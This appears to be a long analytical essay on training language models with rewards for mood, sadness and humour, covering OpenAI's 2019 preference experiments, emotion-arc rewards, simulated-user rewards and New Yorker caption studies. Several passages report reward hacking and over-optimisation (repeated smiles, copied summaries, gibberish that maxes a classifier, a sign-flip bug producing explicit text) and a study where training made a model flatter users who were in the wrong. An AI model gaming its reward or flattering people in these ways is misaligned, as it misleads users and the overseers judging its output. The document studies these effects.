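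A smile can make a scene happier in just one sentence. It depicts a happy character, fits almost any scene with people in it, and is easy for a rater to spot. It also follows the instructions, so it would be harsh to call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. But the reward model scored each continuation separately, so the tenth smile in a row could score as high as the first.

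The vivid policy had a similar habit. All nine of its printed continuations mention a body part, compared with one of the starting model's. Characters crouch with wide eyes, press their lips together and wrinkle their noses. The instructions also mentioned sounds and smells, but the samples contain few sounds and no smells. Gestures are common in fiction, so the starting model probably wrote them often enough for training to amplify them. Nine samples per policy are too few to measure either habit precisely.

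Removing the KL penalty caused much worse problems than these habits. In a test where the reward was the Amazon review classifier's score, the policy responded to every printed excerpt with the same string of words, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier gave such texts an average score of 8, equivalent to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

The team also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for choosing words unpredictably. That produced more varied gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", with the same average score. Unlike the entropy bonus, the KL penalty keeps a policy close to English, because nonsense is very unlikely under the starting model and so incurs a large penalty.

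### Summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues used the same method to train policies to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, with 60,000 human choices for each task. The policies became what the team called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The copying was selective. The Reddit policy began its summary with the first three words of the post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a filler word such as "hi" or "okay".

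Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the model that copied, and found 26 and 29 of them accurate. For the starting model, only 6 of 30 were accurate in each case. The team had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, so copying was consistent with the instructions.

That does not explain why raters preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news. The researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. Raters liked summaries that simply copied the first three sentences of the text even more than the policy's.

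OpenAI concluded that raters wanted to work quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." This fits the finding that raters agreed with one another more often than with the researchers. The 96% win rate over human writers would have been the paper's most impressive result if it could be taken at face value.

Raters may also have used shortcuts to judge the cheerful continuations, such as looking for a smile. A smile is a sign of a happy scene, so this shortcut would usually lead to the same choice as the instructions. With humour, a shortcut could easily lead to a different choice, since a caption can have the rhythm of a joke without being funny.

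As a remedy, the team proposed asking questions with clearer answers. A rater could describe what is wrong with a summary, or suggest a correction, instead of choosing the best of several flawed ones. Two people may disagree about which problem is worst but still agree that both are real.

### Collecting labels during training or in batches

Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting labels. In offline collection, raters judged only the starting model's texts, and the team trained the reward model once. In online collection, raters kept judging new texts from the language model as it trained, and the reward model was retrained 19 times during the run.

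Online data collection made no difference for the two styles. Raters preferred the online policies in 50% of cheerful comparisons and 52% of vivid ones. The researchers suggested that style needs little data because language models already represent sentiment well. For summaries, raters preferred the online policy in 64% of comparisons for Reddit and 65% for news, although the paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71%.

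Online collection was hard to run. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training could ruin the whole experiment, and the team struggled to test each part separately. Raters also had to return their answers within about 30 minutes. Scale AI often identified a poor rater only after the team had trained the reward model on some of that person's choices.

The researchers recommended collecting human choices in batches as a compromise. Developers collect a large batch, train the reward model on it, and keep that model fixed while they train the policy. They then collect another batch using the new policy's texts. This leaves time to check each batch before training on it.

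Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, switched to batches in 2020 and supervised their raters closely. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, but they were choosing between two summaries instead of four, so chance alone would give 50%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters and researchers rose from 0.17 for the Reddit summaries in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020. Agreement among the researchers themselves barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. The scale is a rough way to compare choices among different numbers of options, but these figures suggest that the task had not become much easier and that better training and supervision had brought the raters closer to the researchers' standard.

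### The sign-flip bug

One night, a mistake in the code trained the cheerful policy to do the opposite of what the team wanted. While reorganising the program, someone had reversed the sign of the reward. With the KL penalty included, that would reward the policy both for low scores and for moving away from ordinary English, and the result would usually be gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, which cancelled out the second effect. With r for the reward model's score, the policy was now maximising

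−r − β × log(π/π₀)

The policy was therefore trained to write the continuations with the lowest scores while staying close to natural language. The team had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if its mood was positive, so the reward model had learned to give it low scores. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the excerpt.

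Ziegler and colleagues found it remarkable that the output was "not gibberish but maximally bad". A reward model has to give bad text low scores to steer a policy away from it, so a single sign error can train the policy to produce that text instead. The KL penalty did not prevent this, because it keeps the writing fluent whether the reward is right or wrong.

The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested borrowing an idea from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull an "Andon cord" to stop the production line. With a similar mechanism, a rater who saw four obscene continuations in a row could have halted the training.

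## Sadness: rewarding the emotions in a story

A story can be called sad for its depicted emotion, which is what a character or narrator feels, or for its elicited emotion, which is what the reader feels. The two often go together, but a reward for one can miss the other.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of story pairs labelled by Reddit votes, includes two replies to the prompt "Make me cry in two sentences". Reddit users preferred the one in which a man lies in bed wishing he could wake to find a woman still alive, then tells himself that he will see her again only if he never wakes up. In the other, the narrator feels a pair of arms and smells a familiar scent, then turns to find a first love who had promised to return.

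A program that counted the words "grief", "tears" and "lonely" would give both replies zero. With "alone" on its list, it would pick the readers' favourite by one point, but only because that reply includes the man's wish that "he wasn't alone". If he wished instead that she were lying beside him, both replies would score zero again, though his would be just as sad.

The votes also measure sadness only indirectly. The prompt is for writing that evokes emotion in the reader, but an upvote shows only that someone liked the reply, perhaps for its grim twist. The narrator of the losing reply is probably happy, but a reunion can still make readers cry.

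### Rewarding an emotion arc

An early attempt to train a storytelling model on emotion dealt only with emotions depicted in the story. In *Modeling Protagonist Emotions for Emotion-Aware Storytelling*, Brahman and Chaturvedi (2020) gave a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a title and an emotion arc. The arc set the main character's emotion at the beginning, middle and end as anger, fear, joy, sadness or neutral. For the title "Raw burger" and the arc joy, anger, sadness, the model wrote about Tom, who goes out with friends, is served a raw burger, yells at the waiter and ends up "really disappointed".

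They trained it on 98,162 five-sentence stories. None had emotion labels, so the researchers created them using COMET, a model trained on everyday events and their likely causes and effects. Given an event, COMET produces a phrase describing how the people involved would react. When a babysitter fails to turn up, for example, it predicts that the mother who hired her will be annoyed. A program then converted these phrases into the five basic emotions.

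The researchers then tested two rewards. The first used COMET again, to predict the main character's reaction to each of the five sentences. Suppose the predictions for Tom are "happy", "hungry", "annoyed", "angry" and "disappointed". The program can drop two of these and compare the remaining three with the requested arc, using a measure of word similarity. "Happy", "angry" and "disappointed" are close to the requested joy, anger and sadness, so the story would score well.

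The second reward came from an emotion classifier. It estimated the probability of the emotion requested for each part of the story: the first sentence, the middle three and the last one, each classified separately. The reward was the average of the three probabilities. If they were 0.9 for joy, 0.6 for anger and 0.3 for sadness, the story would score 0.6.

The classifier learned first from 6,857 tweets that people had labelled for the presence or absence of 11 emotions, and then from the stories that COMET had labelled, so no human judgement of a story entered the reward. To check the classifier, the researchers asked three people to label each sentence of 50 stories. Their labels matched the classifier's 70% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the people disagreed with one another, they were often choosing between sadness and anger, or between joy and neutral.

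In training, the model wrote two stories for each title and arc. It drew one at random in the usual way and built the other by always taking the most probable next token. If the random story had the higher reward, training made it more likely, and otherwise less likely:

reward loss = −(r_random − r_most probable) × log p(random story)

Brahman and Chaturvedi expected this loss alone to damage fluency, so they combined it with the ordinary loss for imitating the human-written stories:

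total loss = 0.97 × reward loss + 0.03 × imitation loss

The imitation term serves a similar purpose to a KL penalty. Its weight is small, but the reward loss is multiplied by the difference between two scores, which may also be small. If the scores differ by 0.1, the effective weight is 0.097 for the reward loss and 0.03 for the imitation term.

### What the emotion rewards achieved

The table shows how often the classifier found the complete requested arc in a story, and how many of the story's three parts contained a strong word for the requested emotion.

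| Model | Complete arc matched | Parts with a matching emotion word |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on stories, no arc given | 17.3% | 33.3% |
| Arc given as input, no reward | 31.3% | 40.9% |
| Arc given, COMET reward | 33.6% | 43.8% |
| Arc given, classifier reward | 37.6% | 45.4% |

Most of the improvement came from telling the model which arc to follow. The classifier reward added another 6 percentage points, but the same classifier also scored the test, so that gain could partly reflect the classifier's mistakes.

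Human raters provide better evidence. Brahman and Chaturvedi took 100 titles and arcs and had three people compare each pair of stories. Raters preferred the classifier-trained model's story 50% of the time and the story from the model that received the arc but no reward 34% of the time, with the rest ties. On a scale from 0 to 3, the classifier-trained model's stories scored 1.97 for following the arc, compared with 1.69, and 1.93 against 1.79 for content, so the reward had not made the writing worse. The gap in preference was wider against the model that did not receive the arc (60% to 22%), but that model had no information about what the raters would be looking for.

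Raters were told to judge the main character's feelings and to treat "John became a lawyer" and "John is happy to become a lawyer" as equally joyful, which is a sensible guard against rewarding emotion words. But these ratings have little to do with whether a story moves its readers. In one example given to raters, a family saves for a year to visit the coast, then has to go home because of the rain. The story gets full marks for joy, joy, sadness, though few readers will be moved by it.

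The reward can also miss sadness that a reader would feel, as in this story: "Every Friday Anna laid a place for her father, delighted that he would soon be home. Her mother had still not shown her the telegram." Anna is happy throughout, so a classifier that correctly identified her emotion would report joy. The story is sad because the reader infers from the telegram that her father has probably died, and Anna doesn't know.

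Later projects still use classifiers for this purpose. *EmoStory* (2026) aims to make picture stories that evoke emotions in viewers, but it measures emotional accuracy with a pretrained classifier.

### Collecting the reader's response

A reward for elicited sadness would need readers to report their own feelings. Raters could read two complete stories, then say which story left them sadder and which had the sadder main character. The most useful pairs would be those where raters choose a different story for each question. If the sadder character is always in the story that left raters sadder, a reward model can fit the ratings without learning the difference, and may simply give higher scores to stories with unhappy characters.

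Each pair of stories would need several readers, because a story about a dead parent affects people differently depending on their own lives. A third question, about which story was better written, would help distinguish readers' sadness from their admiration for the writing.

*Social Story Frames* (Mire, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) offers useful categories for such labels. It distinguishes feelings about a story's events and characters, such as sympathy, from feelings about how the story is told, such as suspense, and has a separate category for the storyteller's own emotion. In a test of its system, language models predicted how Reddit users would respond to stories posted on the site, and 382 people rated the predictions. They judged a prediction plausible in at least 94% of the ratings. But the raters had to imagine the reactions of "many readers from this community", and someone can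 predict that others will be sad without feeling anything.

A story-marking rubric in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) offers a partial way to reward sadness. It scores empathy from 0 to 3, and a story gets only 1 if it names emotions without letting the reader feel them. That would penalise a model for filling a story with words like "devastated". A 3 requires the reader to follow the characters' feelings throughout, but a reader can do that without being moved to tears.

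### Predicted readers and simulated users

The closest recent work on stories, *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026), predicts the reader's response to choose what happens next, though it studies suspense and humour rather than sadness. Li, Kapadia and colleagues divided 1,733 stories and 4,012 clips of stand-up comedy into short segments, and had GPT-5.4-mini estimate, from 0 to 100, how much suspense or amusement a reader would feel after each one. They trained a smaller model to predict the next score from the text so far.

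To write a new segment, this model sets a target score, say 35. A larger model writes six candidates, GPT-5.4-mini scores them, and the program keeps the one closest to 35, rather than the highest-scoring one as in ordinary best-of-n. This matters because, left to itself, a language model tended to put a punchline in nearly every segment, whereas human comedians alternated between setting up jokes and delivering them. A sad story presumably needs quiet passages too.

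The method brought the predicted responses 12–35% closer to those for human-written stories, mostly without making the stories less coherent. Because GPT-5.4-mini supplied the training scores, selected the candidates and measured the result, Li and colleagues checked its scores against human ratings. When its scores for two continuations differed by less than 10 points, human ratings showed no clear difference. When they differed by more than 20, the majority of five raters agreed with the model about which was closer to the human original in 82.5% of cases for suspense and 72.2% for humour. The team did not ask people to compare the different methods' stories directly, because raters disagreed so much that a reliable answer would have been too expensive.

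In dialogue, developers have gone further and trained a model on the emotion of a simulated listener. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to comfort people. DeepSeek-V3 played users in 500 scenarios, each with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each of the model's replies, DeepSeek-V3 updated a score from 0 to 100 for how the user felt. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

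PPO training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on an emotional-support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that failed, scoring below 10, fell from 76% to 9%. The same kind of simulated user produced both the reward and the benchmark score, so the result is strong evidence that the model learned to please DeepSeek-V3's characters, but weaker evidence that it would comfort a person. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each score by a fixed procedure, but the simulated user has no feelings to check the score against.

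*Echo-N1* (2025) takes another approach to companion dialogue, combining a learned reward for empathy with one for sounding human. Both rewards come from generative reward models, which write their verdicts as text. Neither project trained a model to make anyone sad, but the same design could use a simulated reader who becomes sadder as a story unfolds.

### OpenAI's story about grief

On 11 March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a story by an unreleased model that he called "good at creative writing". He had asked it for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". The story is 1,172 words long, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*. Its narrator is a chatbot that a woman named Mila talks to for months about Kai, the partner she has lost.

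*The Guardian* published the story the next day as "A Machine-Shaped Hand", with a response by the novelist Jeanette Winterson under a headline describing it as "beautiful and moving". A critic in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Literature Is Not a Vibe* was not convinced by Winterson's case for the story. The Drift's *Close reading ChatGPT's "metafiction"* treated it as pastiche, and in ArtReview Santiago Cortes wrote that the model had "performed an understanding of grief". The headline of The Irish Times' *OpenAI's short story about grief has critics in floods of tears* (2025) also included the words "or outrage".

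These reactions are poor evidence of how sad the story made its readers. The critics knew that a machine had written it, and some were responding to that, or to OpenAI, as much as to Mila. Anyone collecting ratings for a reward would need to hide from raters who or what wrote each story.

It is also unclear how the model was trained. Altman said he did not yet know how or when OpenAI would release it, and Neowin's *Sam Altman shows off outputs from in-development model that sounds more human* noted that his post gave no further information. The Decoder's *OpenAI has trained a language model specifically for creative writing* went further than Altman, who had said the model was good at creative writing but not that it was built for it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it listed writing among the uses it had improved, but an editor's note on Purohit's *Can AI Write Creatively?* said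 it was still unclear whether the March model was GPT-5 or a model that was never released.

We don't know whether OpenAI used a reward for emotion, whose judgements it collected, or how many stories Altman read before choosing this one. If he picked the best of fifty, the story's quality is partly due to best-of-n sampling with a human judge.

### Sentimentality and manipulation

A writer can easily make people cry with a dying dog or a child's unopened birthday present. A reward that measures only how sad readers feel gives a model no incentive to write anything subtler. None of these projects trained a story-writing model on readers' reported sadness, so the evidence about what such training would do is indirect.

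Rewards can teach a model surface habits. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model had to name people's emotions, and its reward depended on matching a list of correct words. It learned to produce long strings of emotion words, because extra guesses might match and were not penalised. The researchers responded by adding a penalty for length. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a subtler case. The company rewarded a playful style in a "Nerdy" personality for its models, and some of the rewarded examples shared a verbal tic. The tic became more common and spread outside that personality, partly because later training reused model-written text. A reward for sadness could make stories about dying dogs more common in the same way.

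Manipulation is a different problem, because the reader's feelings may be exactly what the developers asked for. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) tested what happens when the simulated users from RLVER want validation. With more of these users in training, the model became more willing to side with people who were in the wrong, even when they asked for honesty. Its endorsement score for them rose by 0.174, compared with changes of at most 0.03 when these users weren't added.

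The researchers attribute the effect to the mix of users rather than the emotion reward, because it persisted when they replaced the emotion score with a general rating of the conversation. But the effect shrank to 0.131, and the two estimates' ranges of uncertainty do not overlap. The general rating was also not fully independent, since the model that gave it could see how the users reacted. The emotion reward may therefore be part of the cause.

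Fiction is a milder case, because someone who opens a sad story has usually agreed to be saddened, while a person asking for honest advice has not agreed to be flattered. But if most raters enjoy stories that make them cry, the policy will learn to write for them and not for readers who resent emotional manipulation. Developers could ask raters whether a story earned its effect, or ask again a week later whether they still thought about it. They could also borrow Li and colleagues' idea of aiming for a level of feeling instead of the maximum, so that adding another death to a story that is already sad enough would take it further from its target.

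## Funny captions: the New Yorker contest ratings

None of the projects on emotional stories trained a writing model on readers' own reactions. For jokes, such reactions are available in large numbers. Every week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption, readers send in suggestions, and visitors to its website vote on how funny they are. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released over 250 million of these votes and used them to compare best-of-n, reinforcement learning and DPO on caption writing. Best-of-n and DPO each helped somewhat. Reinforcement learning made the captions no better, and stronger optimisation made them much worse.

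### How readers vote

The data cover 365 contests over eight years, with about 6,000 captions in each. The magazine's staff first remove captions that are offensive, contain personal information or make no attempt at humour. Voters then rate the remaining captions "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny", which count as 1, 2 and 3. The average rating is 1.21. The ten best captions in each contest average 1.82, which is still below "somewhat funny".

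The website uses a bandit algorithm to choose which captions to show. Spreading the votes evenly would give each caption about 130, but most captions are poor and voters would soon tire of them. The algorithm is named after the problem of a gambler who has to divide coins among slot machines without knowing which pays best. In the standard version, it adds a bonus to each caption's average rating and shows the caption with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as a caption gets more votes. A caption that averages 1.4 after 20 votes might be better than one that averages 1.5 after 1,000, so the algorithm shows it to more people. One that averages 1.1 after 85 votes has little chance of winning, so the algorithm soon stops showing it.

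The top 5% of captions receive 821 votes on average and the bottom half about 85, so the ranking is precise near the top, where the editors choose their finalists, and rough near the bottom.

### Turning votes into pairs

To train a reward model on these ratings, Zhang and colleagues had to convert them into pairs of captions, and they used only pairs whose average ratings differed by at least three standard deviations. "Standard deviation" here probably means the uncertainty in the difference, which shrinks as the number of votes grows. If individual votes have a standard deviation of 0.5, two captions with 85 votes each would need averages at least 0.23 apart to form a pair, whereas two with 821 votes each would need a gap of only 0.07.

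On that reading, voting noise would almost never put a pair in the wrong order. This makes the labels much cleaner than the individual raters' choices in OpenAI's 2019 experiment. But the rule removes the closest pairs, so the reward model gets little training in telling a good caption from a slightly better one. People wrote every caption in the contest, so the training data included no captions written by a language model.

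### Who can judge a caption?

The contest's voters had never seen the models' captions either, so the researchers needed another judge. They tested candidate judges on human captions from 200 contests, asking them to tell captions ranked 1–10 from captions ranked 1,000–1,009, which were still in the top fifth of entries. The judge either compared one caption from each group or saw all ten from each and chose the funnier group. Random guessing would be right half the time in both versions.

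| Judge | One caption from each group | Ten captions from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Paid crowd workers, reading a description of the cartoon | 62% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, looking at the cartoon | 61% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reading a description written by people | 67% | 78% |
| Former *New Yorker* cartoon editor, looking at the cartoon | not tested | 94% |

The editor was far better than anyone else. He was evidently Bob Mankoff, who founded the contest and co-wrote the paper, so he may have remembered some of the winning captions. Seeing ten captions at a time probably helped him too. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested five experts from the caption-contest world on captions from 50 contests, showing them one pair at a time. Each pair had a contest's top caption and the one ranked 1,000th. The experts averaged 78%, and Mankoff scored highest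 with 85%.

Careful crowd workers could still have scored only 59%, because the "right" answer was the average verdict of people who choose to vote on *New Yorker* cartoons. A worker who finds other things funny would often get it wrong. Individual voters must also disagree with that average fairly often. Mankoff remarks in the paper that jokes fall flat because people can't always predict what others will find funny.

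The win rates that follow come from two GPT-4 models, which Zhang and colleagues used to judge another model's captions. GPT-4 Turbo compared groups of ten captions. Separately, GPT-4o, given the cartoon itself, compared the best caption from each group. With this setup, it was right 70.5% of the time on the human captions.

### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and DPO

The researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which read a description of each cartoon. They kept 91 contests out of training. For each of these, the model wrote ten captions, and GPT-4 Turbo compared them with ten human captions from the middle of the ranking. The last column of the table gives the win rates as numbers of contests.

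| Method | Win rate against median entries | Contests won, out of 91 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.8% | 23.5 |
| Best-of-n | 35.7% | 32.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 24.7% | 22.5 |
| DPO | 31.3% | 28.5 |

Even with best-of-n, Mistral-7B lost to ordinary contestants in nearly two-thirds of contests. PPO and no further training differed by only one contest. Best-of-n gained nine contests, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because with 91 contests chance alone moves each win rate by about 5 percentage points either way.

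The ranking changed when GPT-4o picked the best caption from each group and compared those two. DPO won 30.2% of these comparisons, the untrained model 12.6% and best-of-n 10.4%. DPO's lead over the untrained model is about three times what chance would typically produce, so it is the better supported of the two improvements. It may also be the more useful one, since a cartoon needs only one caption.

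Best-of-n could raise the average without improving the best caption. If the reward model scores competent, familiar jokes highest, it will filter out the weak captions but may also filter out the oddest and funniest one. But the two measures also had different judges. One read a description of the cartoon and the other looked at the cartoon itself, which could explain some of the reversal.

### Why reinforcement learning may have failed

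Best-of-n and PPO both used a reward model, but only best-of-n beat the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model ranks ordinary captions well but becomes misleading once training changes how the policy writes. Best-of-n has less of this problem because every candidate comes from the unchanged model. Choosing the best of 100 captions gives a KL divergence of only 3.6 from the starting model, and PPO can move much further.

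Their PPO runs support this explanation. As the reward score rose, the win rate fell from 24.7% to 4.95%. GPT-4 Turbo is wrong more than 4.95% of the time when it compares two groups of human captions, so the later captions must have been obviously worse. Gao and colleagues had already measured the same pattern with a gold model.

Something else may still have held PPO back. Part of the gap between PPO and DPO may come from their different starting models. The researchers also chose each method's best run using the same GPT-based measures they reported, which tends to inflate the results of whichever method had the most varied runs. A different learning rate or a stronger KL penalty might have made PPO work, although the best PPO result they found was no better than skipping it.

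The cartoon descriptions were another weakness. Zhou and colleagues checked 379 written by GPT-4o and found errors in 23.5%. A description of two snakes, one of them swallowing a calf-like animal, called them a turtle facing a snake. A writer working from that description has little chance of producing a good caption. But such errors would lower every method's win rate, so they don't explain why best-of-n succeeded where PPO failed.

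A direct test of Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis would be to have voters rate the trained policy's captions, retrain the reward model on the new votes and continue training the policy. Christiano and colleagues fixed their Pong player in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, and a 2026 thesis that returned to the same data changed the reward instead. Their hypothesis is the most likely explanation, but without this test, the experiment can't show whether the reward model failed on unfamiliar captions or the PPO run was badly tuned.

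There is also a simpler difference from OpenAI's success with cheerful prose in 2019. OpenAI's raters judged continuations written by the starting model, whereas the caption reward model learned from human jokes and had to score Mistral's from the first step of training.

### Against the best human captions

The researchers also asked people to compare captions by Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models of early 2024, with the human top ten. Crowd workers preferred Claude's captions 34% of the time, and the editor 1.6%.

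Much of this large apparent disagreement about whether Claude was funny probably reflects how well each judge could tell captions apart. When the workers compared the human top ten with human captions ranked around 1,000th, they chose the weaker group 41% of the time. They chose Claude's captions less often than that, so on this rough comparison they thought Claude's captions were worse than entries that had come 1,000th. The editor chose the weaker human group about 6% of the time, and Claude did no better than that group with him either.

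A win rate from crowd workers can therefore mislead anyone training a caption writer. A model could improve from terrible to mediocre while its win rate rose by only a few points, and a 34% win rate would look respectable to someone who had not measured how often those workers choose the weaker captions anyway.

Example captions in Zhang and colleagues' presentation help explain the editor's view. For a cartoon about aliens at a shopping mall, GPT-4o wrote "We travel light-years, and we still need directions". One of the top human entries was "Oh sure, now you look at a map." Both jokes contrast interstellar travel with getting lost. The human one also implies a long journey, a driver who refused to ask for help and a partner who has been waiting to point that out.

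The models' captions could also be repetitive. In one set of ten from the presentation, three follow the same formula, including "He calls it surfing, I call it stubborn resistance" and "He calls it surfing, I call it acquiescing". Two more begin with "At least". The ten human captions for the alien cartoon include several puns on shop names, but no two share a sentence pattern.

The team measured this sameness with two scores for each set of ten captions. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams counts the different words and short phrases in a set, with a correction for length. The other score turns each caption into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures how close those lists are to one another. The two can disagree, as with the surfing captions above, which end in different words and so do better on the phrase count, but stay close in meaning. Neither score measures whether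 a caption is funny, so a model could improve both by writing ten unrelated bad jokes. Later projects that reward variety have had to combine it with a measure of quality.

The contest's actual voters did not rate the language models' captions in these tests. The Pudding (2022), an online magazine of visual essays, had already put captions by GPT-3, an older model, to those voters by entering ten contests in 2021. Only one caption reached the top 200. Another came 957th out of 4,514, better than the median entry. Since The Pudding submitted one caption at a time, it is hard to say how much luck affected these results.

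### Later models as judges

All of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Language models have improved a lot since then, but for a while they got no better at choosing the funnier caption. Zhou and colleagues tested models from GPT-4 to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both released in 2025) on single pairs of captions and found no significant improvement. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 69%, little better than GPT-4 Turbo.

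The models seemed to understand the jokes. A humour expert found that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured what was funny about a caption, but giving GPT-4o those explanations raised its accuracy only from 73% to 76%. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) makes the related criticism that caption-ranking tests mix understanding a joke with sharing a particular audience's taste.

Zhou and colleagues tried to give models that taste by assigning them roles. GPT-4o scored 76.5% as a female lawyer, compared with 73.5% both with no role and as Bob Mankoff. The models mostly made the same choices in different roles, so their sense of humour appeared to change little.

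Training on votes worked much better. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons, with corrected descriptions and o1-preview's explanations, which raised its accuracy to 84.7%, close to Mankoff's 85%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the experts were always shown the first-placed caption, while the model might be given the tenth instead.

This model is a better judge than the ones Zhang and colleagues had. Zhou and colleagues propose using such a model as a reward for writing captions, but they did not train a writer with it. A good writer's candidate captions are close in quality, so they would be harder to judge than the pairs in the main test. An earlier version scored 82.4% on the main test but only 63.2% on pairs of captions ranked 30–39 and 300–309, similar to the experts' average of 61.6%. The model also learned only from human captions, so it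 could fail in the same way as Zhang and colleagues' reward model.

### Later models as writers

The most impressive recent win rates come from *On the Wings of Imagination* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which uses a series of prompts without training the model that writes the captions. The prompts are based on a version of incongruity theory in which a joke combines two conflicting interpretations. For a cartoon of an office meeting with gigantic coffee cups, a model first identifies the conflict between normal and oversized cups. It then builds a chain of associations from coffee to milk to cow, adds words from a database of jokes, and uses the result to write the caption "HR says we can expense a cow now."

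The method also uses a formula, but only to choose associations. A word from the joke database scores highly if its dictionary meaning is related to the current idea, with a bonus if the two share few neighbouring concepts. Without the bonus, the score was worse at finding useful material. A formula like this may help a writer find promising material even if it could not predict whether a finished caption was funny.

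With the full method, GPT-4o wrote captions that beat human top-ten entries 66.4% of the time. Its win rate was 45.8% with a simpler prompt that asked it to reason step by step, and 20.2% when it was given only the image. Claude 4, a newer model, did about as well as GPT-4o with the full method, at 64.7%.

GPT-5 judged these comparisons, so the figures may not overturn the editor's verdict on Claude 3 Opus. On pairs of human captions, GPT-5 agreed with the contest's voters 73.5% of the time. Random mistakes would pull a win rate towards 50%, so they can't explain the 66% against the contest's best entries, but a consistent preference for the style of model-written captions could. GPT-5 also preferred Shang and colleagues' captions to entries ranked around 1,000th 76.3% of the time, which is only about 10 points higher than their win rate against the best entries.

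The study also reports success rates for several attempts, where a model succeeds if any one of its captions wins. With five attempts, GPT-4o's rate was 89%. Five coin tosses would produce at least one head 97% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of whether GPT-4o can beat the top ten.

Twenty people gave the captions an average of 3.54 out of 5 for funniness, compared with 3.16 for those from the best rival method and 2.47 for those from step-by-step reasoning. This is good evidence that the prompts helped. However, the raters did not compare the captions with contest entries, and some winning entries may have been in GPT-4o's training text.

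In *Hybrid humor*, Sariel, Akleman and colleagues (2026) tried GPT-4o on cartoons from the magazine *IEEE Computer* and were more cautious. They found that it occasionally improved on the original joke, and recommended it as an assistant that gives cartoonists more options. Neither of these 2026 studies tested the models released since the summer. The contest's voters could settle how good those models are if someone entered enough of their captions without revealing the source.

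## A humour reward that did not make captions funnier

Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether their reward model had misjudged unfamiliar captions or whether they had tuned PPO badly. Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, had the same failure with the same caption ratings and looked much harder for the cause. For this master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, he combined a reward model with a computed score for surprise and relevance. People liked the model's captions no better after training with these rewards than before. Lange blames the rewards, not the training algorithm. His experiments clearly show that the rewards can give high scores to nonsense, but they don't show whether better-controlled training could have found funnier captions first.

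### The reward model and the policy

The reward model was a Bradley-Terry model built on BLIP-2, a network that takes in images and text, so it had access to each cartoon. Lange froze most of the network because training all of it led to severe overfitting. He trained the rest on 100 pairs of captions for each of 140 cartoons. He left out captions with fewer than 50 votes, and pairs whose average ratings differed by less than 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. Zhang and colleagues had required a factor of three, so his data included pairs with closer ratings.

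The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, which received only a text description of the cartoon. Lange first fine-tuned it on 69,581 human captions from the top 10% of the ratings. This fine-tuned baseline was the starting point for GRPO, which compared eight captions at a time using the reward

α × humour score + (1 − α) × CoVO

The main version used an α of 0.5, and Lange rescaled the two scores during training so that neither would dominate. He also trained versions on the humour score alone, on CoVO alone and on each half of CoVO.

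### A formula for surprise and relevance

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, proposed CoVO, short for "context-based score for value and originality", as a reward for creative writing in general. For a caption, it is

CoVO = λ₁ log p(cartoon | caption) − λ₂ log p(caption | cartoon)

where "cartoon" means the text description and p is a probability under a frozen language model. Lange used a frozen copy of the fine-tuned baseline. The first term measures relevance. It is high if the model, given only the caption and asked what cartoon it belongs to, would be likely to produce the real description. The second term measures surprise, and is high if the model would have been unlikely to write that caption for that cartoon.

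In practice, both terms are averaged over tokens, and the formula compares each token with the most probable one at that point. If a caption uses a word with a probability of 0.05 where the most probable word has a probability of 0.40, the surprise of the word used is log(0.40/0.05), or 2.08. The most probable word has a surprise of zero.

Lange wanted the two terms to represent the two halves of incongruity-resolution theory. One cartoon in the data shows two sharks talking, one with a mannequin in its teeth. The caption "I had the tailor over for lunch" is surprising because nothing in the description mentions a tailor. It is also relevant because a tailor and a lunch together help explain the shark and the mannequin. The caption would score higher on surprise than a plain description of the scene, and higher on relevance than a joke about parking.

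But a caption can score well on both terms without resolving anything. For example, "The mannequin voted for the other shark" is unexpected, and it makes the description easy to guess because it names both objects, but nothing in it makes the vote fit the scene.

The algebra raises a further problem. By Bayes' theorem, if both weights are 1, the original formula reduces to

log p(cartoon) − log p(caption)

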